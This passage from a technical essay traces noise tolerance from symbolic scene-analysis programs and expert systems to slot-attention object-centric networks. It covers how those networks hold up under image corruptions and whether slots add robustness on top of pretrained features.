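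The comparison could correct a wrong choice of block, but only if the program had already divided the scene into bodies correctly. Falk reports that the program succeeded on a scene with two lines missing from the outline. When one internal edge was missing as well, a local rule misclassified a junction and split the front block in two. Falk chose not to patch the rule and left the reader to decide whether the system or its input was to blame.

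### Shakey's rooms

Falk points out that Guzmán's program never ran on camera data, and Falk's own program looked only at a tabletop. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, had to find its way through rooms. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey The Robot*, dates the project to 1966–1972 and says the robot had a "limited ability to perceive and model its environment". Shakey converted camera images into logical statements about rooms, doors and blocks, from which a planner worked out a series of actions.

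Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, contrasts Shakey's clever reasoning program with the weak edge-finding that supplied its data. He writes that on a very good day, the robot could spend hours moving between places and pushing blocks to reach a goal. Raphael, Duda and colleagues, in *Research and Applications*, their final report to NASA, call the setting a "real laboratory environment". In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks emphasises how much the researchers had prepared that environment, with evenly coloured and carefully lit walls, dark baseboards that stood out against a light floor, and blocks with a different colour of paint on each face. This preparation made edges in the image likely to correspond to real edges in the room.

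In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that AI researchers did the hard part themselves by reducing a messy scene to a few symbols, leaving their programs little to do except search. He proposed robots that had no central description of the world and instead used simple layers of control to connect sensors directly to motors.

The evidence from Shakey fits his criticism of the perception stage well, but gives less support to abandoning symbols, because the robot's symbolic part could recover from some errors. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a table that listed the facts each remaining part of a plan depended on. After every action, the robot looked for the latest point in the plan whose conditions were all true, and continued from there. If a push failed, it could push again. But this worked only if the camera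 and the other sensors had updated the facts correctly.

### Two meanings of "brittle"

Expert systems, which applied hundreds of if-then rules from human specialists, gave "brittle" its usual meaning in the 1980s. John Holland (1986), in *Escaping Brittleness*, used the word for systems that work only within a narrow field and need human help after even a slight change of domain. In their first paper on CYC, *Using Common Sense Knowledge to Overcome Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks* (1986), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued that people fall back on general knowledge and analogies when faced with something unexpected, and that expert systems lacked both.

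Both complaints are mainly about missing knowledge. One of Lenat's favourite examples was a program for skin diseases that receives the details of a rusty car and diagnoses measles. The program has no concept of a car, and a better sensor would not help because the details may all be accurate already. The damaged cube has the opposite problem, since the labelling method has all the knowledge it needs about cubes but the input is wrong.

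Noisy input and missing knowledge can occur together. Another of Lenat's examples is a loan program that approves a teenager who claims to have held the same job for twenty years. The entry is probably a slip, but the program fails to catch it because it lacks the knowledge that small children do not have jobs. As with a misread object, common sense can reveal only errors that produce an absurd description.

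Holland's remedy was a system that learns and revises its own rules. Each rule has a condition such as 11##, where # stands for any digit, so the condition matches any four-digit message that begins with 11. It still matches 1101 after an error in the last digit but not after an error in the first, although a more general rule may still apply. Matching rules compete on how specific they are and how well they have worked before. Holland designed the system to handle changes of domain, and it tolerates noise only in digits that a rule ignores.

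Some expert systems allowed for uncertain input. MYCIN, a 1970s program that helped diagnose bacterial infections, let the physician attach a degree of confidence to an answer. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a), so strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 gave 0.76. It thus handled uncertainty with ordinary symbols and rules, but it still depended on a physician to look at the patient.

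### Graceful degradation

Connectionists, the researchers who favoured neural networks, argued that noise tolerance came more naturally to their systems. Rumelhart, McClelland and the PDP Research Group (1986) called this property "graceful degradation" in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, meaning that performance declines gradually as the input gets worse or parts of the network fail.

One connectionist demonstration is a small network that stores facts about the members of two imaginary gangs. Each person has a unit connected to other units for his gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation. To identify someone from a description, a user activates the units for the properties it lists, and activation spreads to the units for people who have them. If one of five properties is wrong, the right person's unit usually still receives the most activation, unless someone else fits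 the faulty description as well or better.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a defence of symbolic theories of mind, that resistance to noise and damage depends on how a machine implements its symbols. A computer can store each symbol in several places, so that losing one copy does no harm. A rule-based system can also use continuous quantities to choose which rule to apply, and Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that practical expert systems already did this with probabilities.

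The gang example supports them. An ordinary database could count how many properties of each person match the description and return the best match, with the same tolerance and exception. Their point about redundant storage is less helpful for noisy input, because three copies of "ball" are no better than one if the object is a cube. The connectionists used one name for both damage to the machine and errors in the input, but redundancy protects only against the damage.

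Graceful degradation also concerns typical disturbances, and does not imply resistance to adversarial perturbations.

### Giving each error a cost

Designers could make the symbolic programs more tolerant of noise without giving up symbols, but they had to replace the requirement that every rule hold with a preference for interpretations that break few rules.

A standard parser works out how a string of symbols follows from the rules of a grammar, and rejects the string if it does not. *A Minimum Distance Error-Correcting Parser for Context-Free Languages* (Aho and Peterson, 1972) adds rules for wrong, missing or extra symbols and chooses the analysis that uses the fewest of them. For example, if brackets must balance, the string "(()" is an error. Deleting a bracket gives "()", and adding one gives "(())" or "()()". Each repair requires one change, so the parser needs another criterion to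 choose between them.

Shapiro and Haralick (1981) applied the same idea to objects in *Structural Descriptions and Inexact Matching*. They represented an object as parts and relations weighted by importance, and accepted a match if the total weight of whatever failed to match was small enough. A drawing of a cube with one line missing still matches eight of the nine lines in the stored description. However, the number of ways to pair the parts grows too quickly for a practical program to try them all. Seven vertices can be paired with seven others in 5,040 ways, and twenty with twenty in more than two billion billion.

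Line labelling could recover the normal labelling of the damaged cube by assigning a cost to each broken rule, but the costs would have to be unequal. The normal labelling breaks one rule, because the L at the centre has no occluding edge. At least two other labellings also break only one rule. Each makes one of the remaining inner lines occluding, which satisfies the rule for the L but breaks the rule for the arrow at the other end of that line. Equal costs would therefore produce a tie. When Waltz added the convex L to his list, he in effect judged that a missing line is more likely than an impossible arrow.

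Probabilistic logic can state that judgement as a number. Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, gave logical sentences probabilities in *Probabilistic Logic* (1986). If "A" has probability 0.9 and "A implies B" has probability 0.9, then B must have a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, instead gave each rule a weight:

P(x) = exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x)) / Z

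Here x is a complete description of the situation, nᵢ(x) is the number of times rule i holds in it, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An infinite weight would turn a rule back into a strict requirement. If the L-rule has weight 2 and the arrow rule has weight 4, the reading with a missing line is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as either alternative, so the readings are no longer tied.

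A weighted system can also represent uncertainty about its input. *Line Labeling and Junction Labeling*, a 1991 conference paper, points out that the original method needed the correct type for every junction before it could start. In real images, different types of junction can look much alike. The paper therefore treats labelling as a coupled probabilistic system, so the interpretation no longer depends on getting a separate first step right.

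### Learning rules from faulty examples

Inductive logic programming, a family of methods that learn rules from examples, started with the same all-or-nothing requirement. The learner receives background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for rules that imply every positive example and no negative one. To learn "even number", it might receive even(0), even(2) and even(4) as positive examples. If someone adds even(7) by mistake, the learner must reject the intended rule because it does not imply even(7).

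*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) replaced this requirement with a loss. Its system, ∂ILP, generates many candidate rules from a template and gives each a weight. Facts have truth values between 0 and 1. The system applies the weighted rules repeatedly, compares its conclusions with the labels, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The correct rule won't match a wrong label, but it can still have the lowest loss if no other rule in the template fits the labels better.

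To test this, Evans and Grefenstette flipped the labels of the same proportion of positive and negative examples, chosen at random. The wrong labels stayed fixed throughout training. The table gives the mean squared error on test examples. Answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25.

| Task | 5% mislabelled | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.302 |
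| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.486 |
| Connectedness | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.483 |
| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 | 0.686 |
| Son | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 | 0.483 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, ∂ILP's error rounds to 0.000 on four tasks and is negligible on a fifth. Error then rises gradually but unevenly. At 30%, it is still below 0.1 on three tasks but well above 0.25 on "predecessor" and "son". With clean data, ∂ILP had solved all six tasks from every random starting point. The noise experiment did not include another task, part of the children's counting game Fizz-Buzz, which ∂ILP solved from only 10% of starting points even without noise.

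These errors were in the training labels and the background facts were correct, so the experiment does not show what happens when a recogniser misreads an object at test time. Choosing the errors at random also matters. Evans and Grefenstette note that if someone swaps all the positive and negative examples of "even", the system learns a clear rule for odd numbers.

The researchers came closer to testing noisy perception when they connected ∂ILP to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network passed on probabilities, such as 0.8 for a 2 and 0.1 each for a 4 and a 5, and ∂ILP learned rules such as "the left digit is less than the right". It often still found the right rule when training omitted 70% of the possible pairs of digits, while a purely neural baseline got worse as more pairs were left out. But the network recognised only 98% of digits correctly, so it read both digits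 in a pair correctly about 96% of the time (0.98²), and the researchers counted 96% as full success. They used ordinary images, with no added noise or adversarial perturbations.

Evans and Grefenstette's claim that traditional rule learners cannot cope with even one mislabelled example holds under the strict definition, which some older programs had already relaxed. J. Ross Quinlan's FOIL (1990) stopped adding detail to a rule when the detail took more information to state than the examples it explained. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, minimise the size of the program plus the number of examples it gets wrong. If an exception for even(7) would add two to this total and the error adds only one, the learner leaves the error in place. This search uses discrete rules throughout, so tolerating bad labels does not require gradients or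 a neural network.

### Which failures came from the symbols

One way to find the source of a failure is to keep the symbols and change only how the program obtains or checks them. With Waltz's extra junction, or a finite penalty for breaking the L-rule, a program can label the damaged cube using the same vocabulary of convex, concave and occluding edges. Falk's program tolerated some missing lines because it compared a whole predicted scene with the drawing. It failed when a single local rule had fixed the number of bodies beforehand. Shakey's planner could repeat a failed action, but the robot's vision depended on painted blocks and good lighting. In these cases, the failures came mostly from hand-built perception and from rules that allowed no exceptions.

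The skin-disease program that diagnoses a car would fail even with perfect perception, because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A neural network that had learned only about skin could make the same mistake, so the cause is again not symbols as such.

The symbolic representation itself does cause a loss of evidence. Once a program has reduced an image to lines, it can no longer tell a place with no edge from a place where a faint edge fell just below the threshold. Both completions of Mackworth's beam are legal drawings, and the brightness values that might have decided between them are gone. Recovering such evidence requires a system that keeps the image and can return to it. Falk thought that searching the television image again with a more sensitive detector could probably find the three lines missing from his scene at their predicted positions.

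The digit experiment shows that a trained recogniser that outputs probabilities removes much of the rigidity of older symbolic systems. The weighted repairs can still be attacked, because an attacker who could choose which line to erase from a drawing would look for one where the repair with the lowest penalty produces the wrong object.

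## Grouping an image into object slots, and how the grouping holds up under corruption

Guzmán's program SEE grouped regions into bodies with hand-written rules, whereas object-centric networks learn to group from examples, usually without labels that mark where the objects are. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) still describes robust scene understanding as an aim of object-centric learning. Most later systems build on slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). In *QASA* (2026), Ouyang, Dong and colleagues still call it a leading method for finding objects without labels.

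### From pixels to slots

A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors z₁, …, z_N, one for each location, and adds information about position. The slot attention module then creates K slots, s₁, …, s_K, by drawing vectors from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are learned in training. Because all the slots come from the same distribution, any slot can end up describing any object.

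The module compares every location with every slot. Learned linear maps turn the feature at location i into a key k(zᵢ) and slot j into a query q(sⱼ), each with D components. Their dot product gives a score:

Mᵢⱼ = k(zᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

The module converts the scores at each location into shares that add up to 1 across the slots:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), summing over all slots l

The slots compete because each location's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. If the shares added up to 1 across locations instead, several slots could take the same object and leave another object without a slot. A speck of glare may match no object, but its shares still add up to 1, so one or more slots absorb it.

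Each slot next receives a weighted average of the features:

uⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ v(zᵢ), where wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₗ aₗⱼ, summing over all locations l

Here v is another learned linear map. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of an old state to keep, combines uⱼ with the old slot. Another small network then adjusts the result. The new slots produce new queries and the cycle repeats, for three rounds in training. Locatello and colleagues found that the first round puts parts of several objects into one slot, but by the second round the slots mostly specialise in single objects.

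The network learns without labels by reconstructing the original image from its slots. A decoder expands each slot separately into an image, with three colour values and a mask score for every pixel. A softmax across the slots turns the mask scores into mixing weights. The reconstruction is the weighted sum of these images, and the loss is its mean squared difference from the original. The loss has no term for separating objects, so the separation probably emerges because a single small vector can describe one coherent object more accurately than parts of several.

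The loss applies only during training. At test time nothing penalises a bad grouping, and a later stage can use the slots without running the decoder.

### One disturbed location

An invented example shows how a disturbance can move part of one object into another object's slot. Suppose the red cube and the blue ball each cover four locations, and each location is described by two numbers, redness and blueness. Clean cube locations are (1, 0) and clean ball locations are (0, 1). The first slot starts at (0.6, 0.4) and the second at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, the same numbers serve as keys, queries and values, the dot products are multiplied by 5, and each slot becomes its weighted average.

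A clean cube location scores 3 with the first slot and 2 with the second, which gives the first slot a share of 73%. Averaging then makes the first slot redder and the second bluer, so the first slot's share grows to 91% and then 98% over the next two rounds.

If a reflection changes one of the cube's locations to (0.3, 0.7), that location scores 2.3 with the first slot and 2.7 with the second, so the first slot gets only 40% of it.

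| Round | First slot's share of a cube location, clean scene | First slot's share of the disturbed location |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 40% |
| 2 | 91% | 31% |
| 3 | 98% | 21% |

The competition amplifies narrow leads, so it makes both the grouping of clean locations and the error more decisive. After three rounds, the second slot's redness is 0.07 instead of 0.02, although no part of the ball has changed. The first slot's redness falls from 0.98 to 0.92. One bad location would affect an object that covered forty locations much less, since each location would have a far smaller weight in the average.

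A change to the whole scene can do more damage by eliminating the grouping altogether. If haze moved the features at every cube location to (0.6, 0.4) and at every ball location to (0.4, 0.6), the first slot's share of the cube would be 55% in the first round and just over 50% in the second. The slots would become nearly identical. The real module rescales each feature vector beforehand, which can undo a simple loss of contrast like this one, but not a change that makes the features of both objects point in the same direction.

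Several later methods try to make the competition between slots less fragile. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) uses a variant called SA-MESH, which makes the shares sparser. This breaks ties more cleanly and mixes fewer features from other objects into a slot, but a location near a tie can still go entirely to the wrong slot.

Another weakness of slot attention is that it has position information but no explicit preference for connected regions, so one slot may take patches scattered across the image. *Spotlight Attention* (Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to each score that favours compact, separate regions. In the example, a bonus of 0.5 for the first slot at the disturbed location would turn its deficit of 0.4 into a lead of 0.1 and raise its first-round share from 40% to 52%.

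Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, argue that slot attention is too sensitive to the low-level features, such as colour and texture, that it uses to assign regions to slots. They attribute this to training with reconstruction as the only objective. If they are right, slots do not automatically provide the stable evidence, such as shape, that advocates of object representations hoped for.

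### How well the groups match objects in clean images

The usual score for grouping is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It takes every pair of pixels and checks whether the network and the true masks agree on putting the two together or apart. The score then corrects for chance:

ARI = (agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement)

Random grouping scores about 0 and perfect grouping scores 1, or 100 as a percentage. Researchers normally count only pixels that belong to objects, so the score doesn't measure how a model handles the background.

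Locatello and colleagues reported that slot attention scored 98.8 on CLEVR6, a set of computer-rendered scenes with up to six cubes, spheres and cylinders. It scored 91.3 on Multi-dSprites, where flat coloured shapes overlap, and 99.5 on Tetrominoes, where three Tetris-like pieces lie on a black background. The Tetrominoes score excludes one of five training runs, in which the network divided the images into stripes.

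Removing colour from CLEVR6 hardly affected slot attention, which scored 98.5 in greyscale, but it scored only 69.4 on a version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on black. Shading still separates objects in the greyscale scenes, whereas two overlapping white shapes have no visible boundary between them. These results partly support the objection by Tian and colleagues, but colour is only one of the cues that slot attention can use.

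Textured scenes are harder to group, even without corruption. On ClevrTex, which covers similar objects and backgrounds in varied materials, Chakravarthy and colleagues measured a score of 62 for slot attention and 71 with their spatial term added. Slot attention scored only 45 with seven slots instead of eleven. Results like these are one reason many newer systems group the features of a large pretrained network instead.

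### Changing one object or the whole scene

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested whether slots confine a change to the object that changed. They trained slot attention and three other object-centric models: MONet and GENESIS, which extract objects one after another, and SPACE, which puts boxes around foreground objects. For comparison, they trained two kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses the whole image into a single vector.

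The five datasets were CLEVR6, Multi-dSprites, Tetrominoes, Objects Room (up to three objects in a 3D room) and Shapestacks (towers of two to six blocks). Each object-centric model was trained ten times on every dataset and each VAE five times, for a total of 250 networks.

Besides ARI, Dittadi and colleagues measured property prediction. They froze each trained network, then trained a small predictor on 10,000 images to read attributes such as shape, size and position from the network's slots, and tested it on 2,000 other images. The altered scenes appeared only at test time.

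In one group of tests, the researchers changed a single object. They shifted its colour, repainted it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to Multi-dSprites, where the training shapes were ellipses, squares and hearts. A new colour or shape typically left the grouping intact, except with slot attention on Tetrominoes. Repainting lowered ARI moderately in some cases. Predictions about the other objects stayed largely the same.

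Predictions about the altered object often became much worse. The tests left out colour and material after recolouring or repainting, so the errors were in properties that had not changed, such as shape and position. The result supports the argument that separate representations limit damage to one object, but it gives much less support to the idea that each slot describes its object in terms of stable features.

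Retraining the predictor on altered images produced no significant improvement. In the notation y = h(g(x)), altering the images had damaged the description that g produced, and a better h could not easily recover the missing information.

The other tests changed the whole scene, with less consistent results:

- A grey square, 40% as wide and high as the image, covered part of the scene. This had only a marginal effect on grouping in most cases, but the researchers had tried five random positions and kept the one that hid least of the objects.
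- Cropping kept the central two-thirds of the width and height and stretched it back to full size. This often reduced ARI significantly. It enlarges every remaining object by half and can cut objects off at the edge, so the network meets sizes and outlines that were absent from training.
- Adding objects to CLEVR scenes beyond the six used in training affected grouping about as much as the grey square did.

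Property predictions generally got worse under these changes, about as much as they did for the altered object in the first group of tests. Retraining the predictor helped slightly but did not restore the original accuracy. Good grouping was therefore not enough to keep the predictor accurate.

The comparison with VAEs does not show whether the slots caused the robustness. The VAEs showed a similar pattern, but many of their predictions were so close to guessing that Dittadi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. The datasets also make the objects easy to separate, because each object's properties are independent of the others'. Where objects tend to appear together, as forks and knives do, a change to one might affect more than its own slot.

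### A causal model of corruptions

Dittadi and colleagues did not test noise, blur or bad lighting. In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) tested eight corruptions: blur, defocus, motion blur, clouds, white noise, glare, lens distortion and gamma, which changes brightness nonlinearly. They rendered 10,000 test scenes for each experiment with the graphics program Blender.

Corruption tests usually apply one effect at a time at a few fixed levels. Drenkow and Unberath instead specify a causal model, a graph whose arrows state which corruptions influence which others. The severity of corruption i is

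γᵢ = fᵢ(severities of its parents in the graph, εᵢ)

where εᵢ is a random term. In the simplest version there are no arrows between corruptions, and each affects a separate copy of the scene. In another, the corruptions form a chain and accumulate in the order clouds, blur, gamma, lens distortion, motion blur, defocus, noise. Three-quarters of the scenes in the chain have no clouds. Heavy cloud sets blur to its minimum, and strong blur allows a larger change in gamma. Drenkow and Unberath do not claim that these rules describe real cameras. They use them to test whether assumptions about how corruptions arise change the results.

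For each version, they drew severities either uniformly from a range or from distributions that were mostly non-uniform. These were usually half-normal, which gives many mild cases and a few severe ones.

The study covers six object-centric methods. GENESISv2, IODINE and eMORL assign pixels to objects, while GNM, SPACE and SPAIR work with local windows of the image. Slot attention is not among them, so its behaviour under these corruptions can only be inferred from related models. Because results varied greatly between runs, the researchers trained each method three times on clean CLEVR images and reported the run with the highest score on clean images, which makes the figures optimistic.

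They measured mean intersection over union, here called overlap. For one object, this is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask, divided by the number in either. If both masks have 100 pixels and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%. The table gives results for separate corruptions with non-uniform severity.

| Method | Clean | White noise | Blur | Clouds | Gamma | Motion blur | Lens distortion |
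|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR | 73.0% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 23.6% |
| IODINE | 66.2% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 32.8% | 27.8% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
| GNM | 61.3% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 30.0% | 51.8% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| SPACE | 51.1% | 49.2% | 43.0% | 31.9% | 45.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| GENESISv2 | 38.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 35.7% | 28.9% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| eMORL | 18.5% | 17.9% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% | 12.1% |

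Drenkow and Unberath compare each prediction with the mask from the clean image, but lens distortion moves objects. If it shifts an object 20 pixels wide by 5 pixels sideways, a perfect outline of the shifted object shares only 15 of the 25 pixels of combined width with the original mask, an overlap of 60%. Part of the fall from 73.0% to 23.6% under lens distortion may therefore come from objects that were grouped correctly but had moved. Motion blur causes a similar problem because it smears an object across its surroundings.

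Gamma is better evidence of a real failure because it changes brightness without moving any outlines. SPAIR and IODINE still lost more than half of their overlap, while GNM and SPACE lost about a tenth to a sixth. Having a separate representation for each object did not determine how a method responded to the brightness change.

The chain confirms that the ranking can depend on the test. SPAIR starts 12 points ahead of GNM on clean images, but with non-uniform severity both are at 47.1% by the end of the chain. With uniform severity, GNM finishes ahead, at 44.7% to SPAIR's 37.0%.

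Drenkow and Unberath conclude that object-centric methods are not inherently more robust than other networks. Their results show that these methods are not immune to corruption, but the experiments include no network without object representations, so they cannot show which kind is more robust.

### Why white noise did little harm

White noise lowered SPAIR's score by only about two points and IODINE's by less than one. One likely reason is that CLEVR objects are large and mostly smooth. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise from 0.2 to 0.02 but preserves the colour of a smooth object. Convolutional filters can average neighbouring pixels, and a method that pools features over a whole object can reduce the noise further. In a photograph whose class depends on fine fur or feathers, the same averaging would remove useful detail.

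Noise, clouds and gamma changes all leave objects in place, so the clean masks remain the right comparison. Unlike noise, clouds and gamma changes alter neighbouring pixels together, and averaging does not cancel a change that all the pixels share.

Each effect has its own severity scale, so average noise and average distortion are not necessarily equally disruptive. Non-uniform severity can also make a test harsher. For lens distortion, the uniform version draws the main parameter between 0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.05. The non-uniform version uses a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.3 and a mean of about 0.24, nearly five times as large. SPAIR's overlap is accordingly lower in the non-uniform test, at 23.6% compared with 39.6% in the uniform one. Noise also becomes stronger on average in the non-uniform version, but SPAIR's overlap only falls from 72.1% to 71.1%.

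The small effect of noise on smooth synthetic objects at these levels therefore does not imply that object-centric models tolerate noise in general.

### Training on corrupted images

Drenkow and Unberath tested whether a network copes better with corruptions such as gamma and clouds when they are included in training. They trained on 50,000 scenes, giving each corruption a 1% chance of appearing, and compared the result with training on clean scenes only. The table shows overlap before and after the corruptions were added to training, again with non-uniform severity.

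| Method | Clean test images | Clouds | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR | 71.6% → 70.8% | 47.5% → 57.8% | 29.0% → 62.4% |
| GNM | 55.0% → 54.3% | 24.3% → 23.1% | 49.3% → 36.7% |
| IODINE | 64.7% → 28.8% | 30.3% → 21.0% | 27.5% → 29.0% |
| eMORL | 41.1% → 19.7% | 31.8% → 17.0% | 20.4% → 21.9% |
| GENESISv2 | 22.5% → 19.4% | 20.1% → 18.5% | 20.4% → 19.6% |
| SPACE | 12.3% → 73.2% | 12.3% → 38.6% | 12.3% → 61.7% |

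Training on corrupted images more than doubled SPAIR's overlap under gamma corruption and lowered its score on clean images by less than a point. The same training made GNM worse under gamma. After it, IODINE scores the same with and without gamma, but only because its score on clean images fell by more than half.

Drenkow and Unberath suggest that the reconstruction loss is part of the cause, since it rewards a network for reproducing corruption unrelated to where the objects are. This qualifies the earlier argument that reconstruction discourages a network from using faint patterns. Haze and brightness changes affect nearly every pixel, so the same loss strongly encourages a network to encode them.

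The size of the changes may be due more to chance than to the corruptions. The researchers trained only one network per method and condition, and some methods vary widely between runs. SPACE's clean-only network scores the same 12.3% in every test, which suggests that its training failed. eMORL scores 41.1% on clean images here, but 18.5% in the earlier experiment, where the researchers picked the best of three runs. The results support the conclusion that training on corrupted images does not guarantee robustness, but they are too limited to show that it usually does harm.

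The two studies also disagree about whether good reconstruction goes with good grouping. Dittadi and colleagues found that models with lower reconstruction error tended to have a higher ARI, while Drenkow and Unberath found that models that reconstructed images better tended to have lower overlap. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, because Dittadi and colleagues also found a less consistent relationship with overlap-based scores. Reconstruction error is at best a rough warning of a bad grouping at test time, because it rose substantially in the tests with a repainted object or a grey square even when the grouping remained good.

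### The missing adversarial test

Neither study tested its models against adversarial attacks. A short search of papers up to 2026 found no white-box adversarial test of a slot model, though one may exist.

The nearest result comes from models that outline whatever object a user indicates with text, a point or a box. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports an attack that reduced mean overlap on one dataset from 78.42% to 3.96%. Perturbations computed for one model also damaged the results of others. These models do not use competing slots, so the figure does not estimate how slot attention would perform under attack.

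Corruption results cannot fill the gap. SPAIR's 71.1% under white noise is an average over random disturbances. As in the earlier linear example, such an average is very weak evidence about the worst disturbance.

The same reasoning applies to the competition between slots. At location i, the first slot's lead over the second is

k(zᵢ) · (q(s₁) − q(s₂)) / √D

With the slots fixed, this lead is linear in the key. Random noise moves the key in all directions, and most of that movement has little effect on the lead. An attacker can use gradients to find pixel changes that push the key straight towards the second slot. The attacker can also target locations that are already close to a tie and push many of them the same way. Averaging over an object probably helped against white noise, but it would give little protection against these coordinated changes.

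Poor results under corruption are equally unreliable for predicting adversarial robustness. Lens distortion changes many pixels by far more than the usual adversarial budget of 4/255 or 8/255, so a model could fail under distortion and still withstand small adversarial perturbations.

An attack on slot attention should be practical, because the module is differentiable from the pixels to the slots and PGD can backpropagate through all its rounds. But a careless attack could overstate the model's robustness. The starting slots are random, so a perturbation computed for one draw may fail on the next, and an adaptive attacker would average the gradient over several draws. The softmax can also shrink the gradient. With two slots, the slope of one slot's share a with respect to the difference between their scores is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a tie but only about 0.02 at a share of 98%. The attacker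 can avoid this by targeting the scores Mᵢⱼ directly.

A test would also have to check the contents of the slots, not only the masks. An attacker may leave the grouping intact and change only what a slot contains, so that a later stage classifies a correctly outlined cube as a ball. Dittadi and colleagues observed a milder form of this without an attacker, where the grouping held but predictions about the altered object got worse. Perturbing only the cube's pixels would also test whether the slots keep objects separate. If the predicted colour of another object then changed, the slots would have failed to confine the damage to the cube.

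## Whether slots add robustness to pretrained features

The slot models in the RobustCLEVR tests learned their image features from the same kind of rendered scene that they had to group. Most recent slot models instead start from a large network already trained on a huge collection of photographs. A common choice is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on 142 million images, which outputs a vector for each patch of an image. Researchers usually keep this network frozen, meaning they use its outputs, the *pretrained features*, without training it further.

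DINOSAUR, a widely copied design, uses slot attention to group the patch vectors into slots, and its decoder reconstructs those vectors instead of the pixels. If such a system performs well under new lighting or textures, the robustness may come from the slots, the pretrained features, or both.

### Separating the slots from the features

Write φ for the pretrained network and s for the slot module, so that the whole system is

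y = h(s(φ(x)))

Suppose that φ outputs nearly the same vectors for a cube in bright light and in dim light. The slots will then be stable too, but a system without slots could be just as stable. To find out what the slots add, researchers have to compare this system with

y = h′(φ(x))

where φ is the same network and h′ is a later stage trained directly on its patch vectors. As with shape bias, they also have to control for the training images, and here for the number of vectors that the later stage receives and the size of that stage as well.

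Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, ran a comparison without these controls. They trained policies (networks that turn camera images into robot actions) to imitate demonstrations in a simulator. One policy used SAVi, a version of slot attention for video. The others used R3M, which was trained on videos of people's everyday activities, or DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. R3M and DINO each summarised the whole image in a single vector.

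When the task was to push a cube to a target, the R3M policy succeeded in 88% of trials and the SAVi policy in 69%. When the other objects in the scene had unfamiliar colours, R3M fell to 26% and SAVi to 55%. The DINO policy never succeeded, even in familiar scenes. However, the researchers had trained SAVi on images from the tasks themselves, with randomly varied colours and positions, and used R3M and DINO without further training. SAVi's smaller loss could therefore come from its slots or from its training images.

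### New combinations of familiar properties

Answering questions about images is a better-controlled test. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, trained 684 question-answering networks on 15 kinds of image representation. Large pretrained networks without slots did about as well as the best slot models, but typically needed a larger question-answering network. Adding slots to DINOv2 gave comparable or better accuracy with less computation.

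Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, then tested one kind of distribution shift, new combinations of familiar properties. For example, a network might train on red cubes and blue spheres, then answer questions about a blue cube. They rendered scenes in three styles, CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, and reserved 20% of the possible combinations for testing. The easy, medium and hard training sets had equal numbers of images but progressively fewer of the remaining combinations.

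Each question-answering network received either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or seven slots computed from them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the slots added on new combinations. The small network had two layers and the large one had five.

| Scenes | Small network: easy | Medium | Hard | Large network: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
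| Super-CLEVR | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The slots mostly helped the small network, and the large gains were all on CLEVRTex. On the hard version, the small network scored 50.0% with patches and 55.6% with slots, while the large network scored 55.4% with patches. Adding slots to the small network therefore raised its score about as much as adding three layers. This suggests that the patch vectors already contain most of the relevant information and that slots make it easier to extract.

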